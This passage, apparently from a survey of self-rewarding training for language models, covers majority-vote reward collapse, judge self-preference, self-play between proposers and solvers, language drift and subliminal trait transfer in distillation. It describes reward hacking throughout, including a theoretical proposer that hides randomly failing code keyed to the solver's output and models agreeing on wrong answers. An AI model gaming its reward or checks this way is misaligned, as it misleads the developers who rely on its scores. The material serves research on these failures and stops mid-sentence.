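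Tuning the settings only delayed the collapse. Even with the most stable settings the team could find, training on the 17,000 problems failed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards for confidence also failed. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers, and the model's answers became far too brief. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty, and the model padded its answers with repetition.

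The number of problems mattered more than most settings. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. For one run, the team deliberately chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model learned those wrong answers, yet its scores on other mathematics tests improved. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, while a large one shifts its general behaviour.

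Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise mechanism. In a simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one of them are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The term $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone. The term $v$ is common to all problems, like a general fondness for answering 0, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its influence. With a majority vote among three answers, the average push on a problem is

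$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is now the probability of one answer. The push is zero at even odds and otherwise favours whichever answer leads. When training covers $N$ problems, the average change in each one is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}F(z_i) + \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push across all problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second doesn't, because every problem trains the common part.

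If half the problems lean each way, their pushes cancel. But a small imbalance grows for as long as the problems remain undecided, meaning that the leading answer has a probability below about 79%. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow and eventually drags the minority over. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^\star / F_0)}$$

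problems, where $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible push and $F_0$ is the push at the start. Take an invented value of $\lambda = 0.1$. If the leading answers start at 62%, the threshold is about 490 problems. If they start at 75%, it is about 10,000.

In a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, removing the common direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory predicted individual runs poorly and underestimated how often the network would collapse. A bonus for varied answers stopped the model from favouring one answer everywhere, but the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still fell.

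### Keeping a self-consistency reward stable

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. They held back 1% of the problems with known answers, which let them stop training near the peak. Training on only the easiest third of the problems avoided collapse for three passes through the data, even when they picked that third by how strongly the model's answers agreed. They also kept the starting model's majority answers fixed throughout training, which made training stable and worked about as well as fresh votes. Fixing the answers stops changes in the model from changing the reward and alters little else, so this result is good evidence that updating the reward caused the instability.

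*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority answers falls steadily before performance drops, so checking them against a small set of known answers could give early warning. Training became stable when the experimenters left out the wrong majority answers, but this requires knowing which ones are wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes methods that don't require this knowledge. Co-Rewarding requires agreement across related questions and uses a slowly updated teacher, and TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey notes that all of these methods still base the reward on the model's own answers.

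The timing of the collapse can help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on correct answers. For seven models trained under majority voting, He and colleagues counted the steps until almost none of the rewards were accurate. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

### Judges that favour their relatives

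A separate judge avoids the most direct form of self-agreement, but it may still favour answers that resemble its own. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that a strong model often prefers its own answers because they are better, which makes self-preference easy to overestimate. However, some judges also prefer their own answers when these are objectively wrong.

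A judge may pick its own wrong answer by accident, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem is probably bad at grading it too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

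The remaining difference varied widely between models. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better than a right one, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 0.3 points. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points harsher on its own inferior news summaries than on those of others.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. More capable judges were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judges compare answers on one quality at a time, rather than give an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

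The risk in a self-rewarding loop is that the model overrates the answers most typical of it, which would narrow its style a little further each round. A uniform bonus for its own writing would not affect how the answers compare, because they all come from the same model.

*Preference leakage* is a judge's bias towards a student model trained on output from the judge or a closely related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on answers from different teachers, then had the teachers judge the students. Their score is the gap between a judge's win rate for its own student and the average of two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If a judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the gap is 10 points, so the score is 20%. The table gives the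 scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias score was almost zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Training with DPO on a teacher's preferences instead of its answers reduced the leakage from 23.6% to 5.2%.

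The judges could rarely recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits reduced the leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. An independent judge should therefore come from a different model family, and ideally should not have helped produce the policy's training data.

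### What anchors a judge that keeps learning

If a judge learns only from its own verdicts, nothing corrects its mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite experiments with a system called URPO in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable judge, and human preference data was still necessary. Systems that deliberately train a judge therefore need a source of information that doesn't depend on the judge's current verdicts.

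*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model sets tasks, a solver answers them and a judge scores the answers. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish. It learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. In half the pairs, the solver's answer ranks above the task-setter's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the solver's direct attempt.

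These assumptions are only roughly true. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. When the solver's answer was assumed to be better, Opus picked it 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. When the assembled answer was assumed to be better, Opus picked it only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70% to 80% in later ones. So only about 55% of the judge's first batch of labels were right.

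The co-trained judge still helped. With a 4-billion-parameter solver, the co-trained and frozen-judge versions performed similarly for three rounds, then the frozen version levelled off while the co-trained one kept improving through the tenth. The co-trained version finished with an average of 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers, against 52.7 for the frozen version, and 20.8 against 16.4 on open-ended tasks. The gains were much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B as the solver, whose open-ended score rose only from 17.0 to 17.3. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading systems.

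Kimi K2 (2025), from the Chinese lab Moonshot, acts as its own critic on open-ended requests by comparing pairs of its answers against written rubrics. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic on answers to tasks with checkable results. These external checks constrain the critic directly only on those tasks, so its judgments of a story or a piece of advice improve only if what it learns there carries over.

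DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) pairs a model that writes mathematical proofs with a verifier that grades them. The verifier's grades are anchored to human experts' scores for an initial set of proofs. A verifier trained only to match these scores could give a bad proof the right low score but cite a flaw that doesn't exist, so DeepSeek also trained a second checker to test whether the reported flaws were real. As the proofs improved, DeepSeek retrained the verifier on harder ones. In the last rounds, it replaced the experts' labels with labels the models produced through repeated verification and checking, so the link to human judgment became indirect.

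When a task's solutions are very easy to check, a model may be able to train without outside labels. He and colleagues trained small models on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. After about 200 steps, the rewards became less accurate as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that passed its own check. The rewards then became more accurate again, and true performance rose throughout. However, the method was fragile. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with one checking prompt and failed with another, while an instruction-trained version succeeded with both.

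### Regrading as a test of co-adaptation

To find out whether a rising score reflects better answers or a changed judge, developers can save early versions of both models and regrade. Let $J_0$ and $J_1$ be the judge before and after training, and $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ the policy's answers to the same prompts at those times. The change in the average score splits into two parts:

$$J_1(Y_1) - J_0(Y_0) = \underbrace{J_0(Y_1) - J_0(Y_0)}_{\text{answers changed}} + \underbrace{J_1(Y_1) - J_0(Y_1)}_{\text{judge changed}}$$

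Suppose the score rises from 6 to 8, but the old judge gives the new answers only 6.5. The change in the answers then accounts for half a point of the rise, and the change in the judge for the other 1.5. If the new judge gives the old answers 7.5, it has mostly become more lenient. If it still gives them 6, its standards have shifted specifically in favour of the new answers.

That shift could be co-adaptation, or the new judge could have learned to recognise real improvements that the old one missed. Comparing the two saved judges can't show which, so the test also needs an unrelated judge or, better, hidden human labels. Suppose the old judge picks the new answers in 55% of pairs and the new judge picks them in 85%. If an unrelated judge picks them in 57%, that would suggest co-adaptation, while 84% would suggest real progress. Win rates are also safer than average scores when the judge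 is a reward model, because its whole scoring scale can change between versions.

Majority voting provides strong evidence that a policy and its reward can deteriorate together, but there the same model acts as the policy and produces the reward. The case is similar for the code models that reviewed their own programs, whose acceptance scores rose as the programs got worse. There is little evidence that a policy and a separately trained judge drift together. Theoretical work and surveys describe this as a risk, but the experiments with co-trained judges mostly found improvement, over few rounds and with small models.

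Chu and colleagues ran part of the test. On a fixed benchmark for reward models, their judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.9% over the ten rounds, and from 85.1% to 89.8% on pairs where the worse answer had the more polished style. A Gemma model, unrelated to the solver or the judge, scored the solver's creative writing at 20.8 before training and 30.4 after. Both results count against co-adaptation. Chu and colleagues did not regrade each round's answers with the original judge, which would have shown how much of the rise in reward came from changes in the judge.

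*JET* (2026) comes closer to the full design. It revises the program that runs an AI agent together with the judge that scores the agent's work. The researchers developed one program under a fixed judge and another under an evolving judge. Both judges then scored the same records of each program's work, and the researchers compared these scores with the true rewards. On partly completed tasks, the evolved judge's error was lower than the fixed judge's by 23% for the program developed alongside the evolved judge and by 25% for the other program. If the evolved judge had merely adapted to its partner, it should have lost its advantage on the other program's work.

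The fixed judge remained more accurate than the co-trained one on complete failures. Any co-trained judge is worth testing for this weakness, because a policy that starts to exploit its reward may produce the kind of bad answer that no longer appears in the judge's training data.

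## Self-play between a model that sets problems and one that solves them

In *self-play*, a model learns by interacting with a copy of itself or with another model that is also learning. This needs little or no new data from people, and it produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. But when the models interact in language, they can adapt to each other in ways that are useless to anyone else.

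### Agents that drifted from English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks at Facebook to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each network had private values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised with reinforcement learning. When the team updated both networks, their messages drifted from human language. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces a sample from *The Atlantic* in which one network repeatedly sends lines like the title. Such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal, and the reward depended only on the deal.

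The team therefore froze one agent and trained the other, giving it one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. Facebook's own account, *Deal or no deal*, says this was meant to stop the agents from developing their own language. The trained agent still adapted to its frozen partner. It averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against that partner, compared with 5.4 for an agent that only imitated people. Against real people it averaged 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the imitator, because fewer of its negotiations ended in agreement.

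Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured language drift in a translation game between two models. The first translated French captions into English, the second translated that English into German, and the training reward depended only on the German. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. Joint training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4.

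Rewarding fluent English helps, but two models can still use fluent English as a private code. In the paper's example, a sentence about democracy comes to mean two elephants and a lion. The team therefore also rewarded English messages that matched the captioned picture. With both rewards, the English score was between 23.7 and 26.2, depending on which language model judged fluency. Keeping the English intelligible also improved the final German translation in this game, raising its score to about 28.

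In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found a method that needs no outside signal during the game. They repeatedly trained a copy of the two translators on the task, then had the original French-to-English model briefly imitate the copy's English. Brief imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than odd ones, so it filters out much of the drift. The German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score held steady. When they went back to ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving, so the pressure to drift had been there throughout.

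Today's language models start with much better English, but self-play can still make their writing less varied. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used a modified version of the Facebook negotiation game. Self-play made the dialogues less diverse and did not appear to teach high-level negotiating tactics.

### Proposers and solvers

In much recent self-play, a *proposer* writes problems and a *solver* tries to answer them. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that are difficult but possible for the current solver, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. J-Zero adds a judge that is trained alongside them.

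Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, compare the rewards in two well-known systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. If $p$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's rewards are

$$r_{\text{Absolute Zero}} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } p > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{R-Zero}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac12\right| - \text{repetition penalty}$$

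If two of the solver's eight attempts at a problem succeed, the proposer earns a reward of 0.75 in Absolute Zero and 0.5 in R-Zero, before any penalty. If four succeed, it earns 0.5 in Absolute Zero and 1 in R-Zero. Neither system rewards a problem that the solver always gets right.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ mainly in what counts as success. Absolute Zero sets programming tasks and runs the code to find the true answer, and the solver earns a reward of 1 for matching it. R-Zero has no outside answers, so an attempt succeeds if it matches the solver's own most common answer. R-Zero's reward doesn't distinguish a good, difficult problem from a question that leaves out a necessary number, because both split the solver's answers.

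### Why games with fixed rules are safer

In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can make the game harder for its opponent only by playing better. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that no comparable rules constrain a written question. A proposer can earn its reward with a few templates that reliably confuse the solver, whether or not the solver learns anything from them.

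Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a sufficiently capable proposer could stop the solver from learning. In their system, the same model inserts bugs into real software as the proposer and tries to repair them as the solver. The proposer earns −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that every repair attempt fails to fix. For any other valid bug, it earns $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed.

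Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each with probability $p$ of success. All eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, so the expected reward for a valid bug is

$$1 - 1.8\left[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\right]$$

This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. The proposer therefore does best with bugs that the solver fixes about a quarter of the time, even if the solver learns nothing from them.

A proposer that can write any code could arrange that. It could insert a function that works at random 26% of the time, then scramble the rest of the program so that the solver can't find the function. Running the tests twice would expose the randomness, so the function could instead use the exact text of the solver's code to decide whether to work. The same repair would then always give the same result, but whether a new repair passed would still be a matter of luck. Wei and colleagues call this a *dominant strategy*,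 because the proposer gets its best reward whatever the solver does. A chess player can't do this, because the rules don't let players set their own chance of winning.

A proposer with less freedom could still concentrate on one narrow skill. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can keep adding digits until the solver's success rate reaches the target. The solver then gets better at multiplication and little else.

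These strategies are theoretical, and the paper does not report that its model found them. Over 150 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It also did better than a version trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The results were almost as good when the team rewarded the proposer only for producing valid bugs, regardless of the solver's success rate. The part of the reward that a dominant strategy would exploit therefore contributed little to the gains. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the problems on varied real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

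Fixed rules also don't guarantee that a model will cooperate well with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Self-play would favour accepting any positive offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

### The *Survive or Collapse* experiments

Researchers have mostly tried to stabilise self-play by improving the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the selection of problems for the training data matters more than the reward. They used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base for both roles, with a different prompt for each. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicted what the program would print.

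A *data gate* limited the solver's training to programs that ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs. With the gate off, the solver could train on any response in a readable format.

The team also varied both rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with its own other answers (self-consistency). The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often. Failure meant missing the true output in some runs, and in others it meant disagreeing with the output the proposer had claimed, which could be wrong.

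The table gives the solver's final accuracy in the seven configurations. The last column is for a second task, in a much simpler programming language.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
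| Claimed output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all three runs with the gate learned, including two in which the solver's reward never used a true answer. All four runs without it ended with accuracy below 1%. They also collapsed on two related tests, one that asked the model to work out a program's input and the other to write code.

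### Two routes to collapse

With a self-consistency reward, the ungated solver learned to give matching answers instead of correct ones. Pu and colleagues found that the gap between its reward and its true accuracy came close to 1 within about 200 steps, which means it earned nearly the full reward while getting nearly every answer wrong. Once all 16 answers in a GRPO group match, they earn the same reward, so no training signal remains to correct the model.

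Solvers rewarded for true outputs failed in a different way. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer. For example, Python may print a set's items in a different order on each run. A solver can reason correctly about such a program and still be marked wrong. As these programs filled the training data, the reward stopped reflecting whether the solver understood the code.

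This explains why the solver stopped improving, but not why its accuracy fell from 14% to almost zero. Random errors in a reward usually slow learning without reversing it, so something was probably reinforcing bad answers. The two roles also shared one set of weights, so learning to write strange programs may have damaged the model's ability to predict the output of ordinary ones. Training a separate model for each role could test this.

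### Why a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse

In the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency reward, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They suggest that access to true outputs led the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, which made it easiest for the solver to reach a consensus. The reward did not depend on whether the consensus was correct, so the solver collapsed faster when agreement was easier.

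The evidence for this explanation is limited. Elsewhere, the paper argues that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which would predict the opposite. In the simple language, the solver also ended with higher accuracy when the proposer's reward used true outputs (0.38 versus 0.18). The Python result still shows that giving one model better information may not help if the other model's reward doesn't depend on the true outputs.

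### A leaking gate

Real filters make mistakes, so the team also tested gates that let through a fixed share of the programs they should have rejected. These runs used the proposer's claimed outputs and the self-consistency reward.

With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak. Comparing the reward with true answers on the training problems would therefore have given a much earlier warning than the test results.

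With the 40% leak, the average score on a mixed set of tests that included other kinds of problem was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A developer who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse on the task the model was training for.

The leak rate can greatly understate how much bad data gets in. If a share $v$ of the proposer's programs are valid and the gate lets through a share $\varepsilon$ of the rest, then the bad share of the admitted programs is

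$$\frac{(1-v)\,\varepsilon}{v + (1-v)\,\varepsilon}$$

If half the proposed programs are valid and the gate admits 5% of the invalid ones, about 5% of the admitted programs are bad. If only a tenth are valid, the same gate makes 31% of the admitted programs bad, and a gate that admits 40% of the invalid ones makes 78% bad. How safe a gate is therefore depends on the proposer, which changes during training.

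A 5% leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. In another run, the team kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced the same leak. Accuracy matched the strictly gated run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strictly gated run. The reason for the difference is unclear. Perhaps a model trained on clean data is more sensitive to bad data, or perhaps similar runs vary a lot. Repeated runs would help to settle this.

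### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability with any of the rewards they tested, and that none of those rewards is enough without one. The second conclusion holds for Python but not for the simple language, which has 15 operators, such as addition and comparison, and in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. In that language, the solver's reward determined whether accuracy held steady or collapsed without a gate. Solvers rewarded for true answers finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting accuracy of 0.53, while solvers with a self-consistency reward fell to 0.38 and 0.18.

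The paper answers that the simple language itself acts as a gate, because it can't produce ambiguous outputs. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim: a gate is essential only when some problems have no stable answer. If they all have one, a reward based on true answers can prevent collapse by itself. The explicit gate may still have helped the solver learn, since the gated runs finished between 0.60 and 0.63. But each test had only 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 means little.

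A gate can remove bad questions, but it may not be enough to prevent collapse, because it can't stop a solver's answers to a good question from agreeing on a wrong result. The models that collapsed under majority voting were training on ordinary mathematics problems, which have definite answers and should pass such a gate. The runs in *Survive or Collapse* may also have been too short to show this failure, since they lasted at most 700 steps and the most stable of the majority-voting models took longer than that to collapse.

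The gate also depends on outside information, because it has to run each program to find out whether the output is stable. So even the gated runs whose rewards used no true answers relied on an external check to choose their data.

### Proposers that stop producing new problems

A strict gate doesn't keep the problems varied. In the gated Python run with true rewards, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps while new problems kept arriving. It then improved more slowly as it reused old problems, and stopped improving after about step 440. Late in a strictly gated run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs qualified for training. Loosening the gate didn't help, because the extra programs were bad.

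Repeated retraining loses rare text largely by chance, but in self-play the reward itself narrows the output. Once a proposer finds a type of problem that earns a high reward, training makes that type more common and other types rarer. Wei and colleagues saw a simple version of this when they asked their model to insert bugs without further guidance. It mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code, or to undo past changes from a project's history, produced more useful bugs.

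Dineen and colleagues trained separate proposers and solvers with R-Zero over five rounds and found that nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the solver's average agreement with its own most common answer rose from 50% to 86% over that period, so the typical problem had become too easy. Measures of the range of question types and of how much a model could learn from the questions stopped improving.

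R-Zero penalises repeated wording, but a proposer can avoid the penalty by putting new words into an old template. In the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, a standard measure of repeated wording stayed flat and did not detect the problem. Yu and colleagues' measure of varied wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again. The recovery was misleading because the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. A measure of variety needs to compare the content of the questions and account for their length.

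### Grounding problems in documents

One way to keep problems varied is to give the proposer new material. In SPICE, the proposer writes questions from documents that the solver can't see, and the documents supply the answers. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to tasks with no single correct answer, such as summaries and plans. Its proposer works from Wikipedia articles, and the solver has to search for the information it needs. A frozen copy of the starting model writes a rubric from the article and grades the answers.

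The frozen judge also rejects tasks that refer to people or things the solver couldn't identify, or that have little to do with the article. The next table shows the results when the team removed parts of the system. Each score is the average over eight tests, graded by a separate model, for a solver with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full system | 43.1 |
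| Proposer frozen after the first round | 40.5 |
| No gate | 37.4 |
| No penalty for long answers | 32.8 |

Without the gate, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that didn't draw on the articles but still earned it a reward. Without the length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to score them higher, and it eventually shortened its reasoning to make room for them. Both versions performed nearly as well as the full system for two rounds and fell behind only in the third, so a two-round experiment would have missed the decline.

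Freezing the proposer avoided collapse but limited progress. By the third round, the solver met an average of 71% of the rubric on the frozen proposer's tasks, well above the 50% target. Updating both models was worthwhile here, as long as the gate and the length penalty were kept.

### A few human examples

Yu and colleagues tried to steer R-Zero with a small amount of human data. Their version, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 questions collected from the web. The proposer's prompt for each new question includes zero to five of these as examples. The solver trains on both human and generated questions that are moderately difficult for it. The proposer's questions stayed varied and did not grow longer.

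The scores below are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner was trained on the full set of human questions, without self-play.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
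| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few did better than R-Zero at both model sizes, and even 1% of the human data helped. SPICE, which uses documents instead of example questions, did about as well as R-Few. Small differences in the table mean little, because Yu and colleagues took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper instead of repeating the training. The results don't show how much of R-Few's gain came from better problems, because the solver also trained directly on the human questions.

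### Vocabulary dropout

Dineen and colleagues restricted the words available to the proposer instead of changing its source material. For each batch of problems, *vocabulary dropout* bans a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer could use, apart from those needed for formatting. Because the banned tokens change with each batch, the proposer can't settle on one fixed phrasing. The method limits the proposer's options as the rules of a game would, but crudely, because it ignores what the tokens mean.

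With 8-billion-parameter models, banning 25% of the tokens raised the solver's average score on six mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8. With 4-billion-parameter models, the same ban lowered it from 38.3 to 36.5, while a 15% ban raised it to 39.3. Larger models probably have more ways to express a problem when some tokens are banned.

Vocabulary dropout made the problems more varied but did not make their answers more reliable. In every version, with or without it, the share of problems for which the proposer gave the correct answer fell during training, from between 56% and 81% to between about 32% and 39%. By the end, most of the answers the solver was rewarded for matching were wrong. An execution gate would catch many unusable programming problems, but it could not be used here because these were mathematics problems written in ordinary language, with no program to run.

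As an outside check, the team then had GPT-5-mini independently solve the final problems from the 8-billion-parameter runs. They kept only the problems where its answer matched the proposer's, between 20% and 31% of each set. A new 4-billion-parameter model trained on the problems kept from the vocabulary dropout run averaged 41.3 on seven tests, compared with 38.2 for one trained on those kept from ordinary R-Zero. More varied problems therefore still helped after the check had removed most of the wrong answers.

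## Traits passed from a teacher model to a student

In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher that stays fixed, unlike in self-play, where both models keep changing. Along with the teacher's skills, the student can pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on, even from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

### Copying answers or probabilities

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's answers learns from *hard labels*, which contain only the token the teacher picked at each position. *Soft-label* distillation also gives the student the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the teacher could have picked. If the teacher gives "dog" 40%, "cat" 35% and "owl" 5%, the hard label might be "dog", while the soft label includes all three probabilities and those for thousands of other tokens.

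The two methods can differ in who writes the text. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes it and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each of the $N$ positions. Training then lowers the average divergence between the student's probabilities $p_S$ and the teacher's $p_T$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<n})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n})\big)$$

where $y_{<n}$ is the text before position $n$. This is the same divergence as in a KL penalty, but here it pulls the student towards the teacher.

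### Numbers that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from unrelated data, and called this *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, the teacher was instructed to love owls in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. The teacher then continued thousands of short number sequences, and a filter discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) that this removed 23% to 38% of the replies. The training set was 10,000 of the remaining replies.

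The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than before. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but inconsistent in open models. Traits also passed to the student when the teacher had acquired them through fine-tuning, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

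In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal, using the training setup that worked best for each. The last column gives results for the same students without the default system prompt used in training.

| Animal | Before training | After training | After training, prompt removed |
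|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 | 2.6 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 71.9 | 7.9 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 21.4 | 1.0 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 50.4 | 12.9 |

The default prompt describes the model only as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, yet the preference nearly disappeared without it. A different prompt could strengthen the effect. With a prompt that named the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, wolf answers reached 98%, but cat answers never exceeded 1.3%.

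One-word answers can also mislead. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mention the teacher's animal in everyday writing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that because the teachers in these studies all favour their animal, a student that names it may have acquired only the concept, not the preference.

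In the main control, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no trait shows no such shift. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across the teacher's replies, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. Transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, so most of the signal did not come from how often each number appeared.

That isn't true of every model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number with a random draw that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, a very small model, and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B.

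### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between models with different starting weights, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any data, that step can't increase the student's loss on the teacher's training objective.

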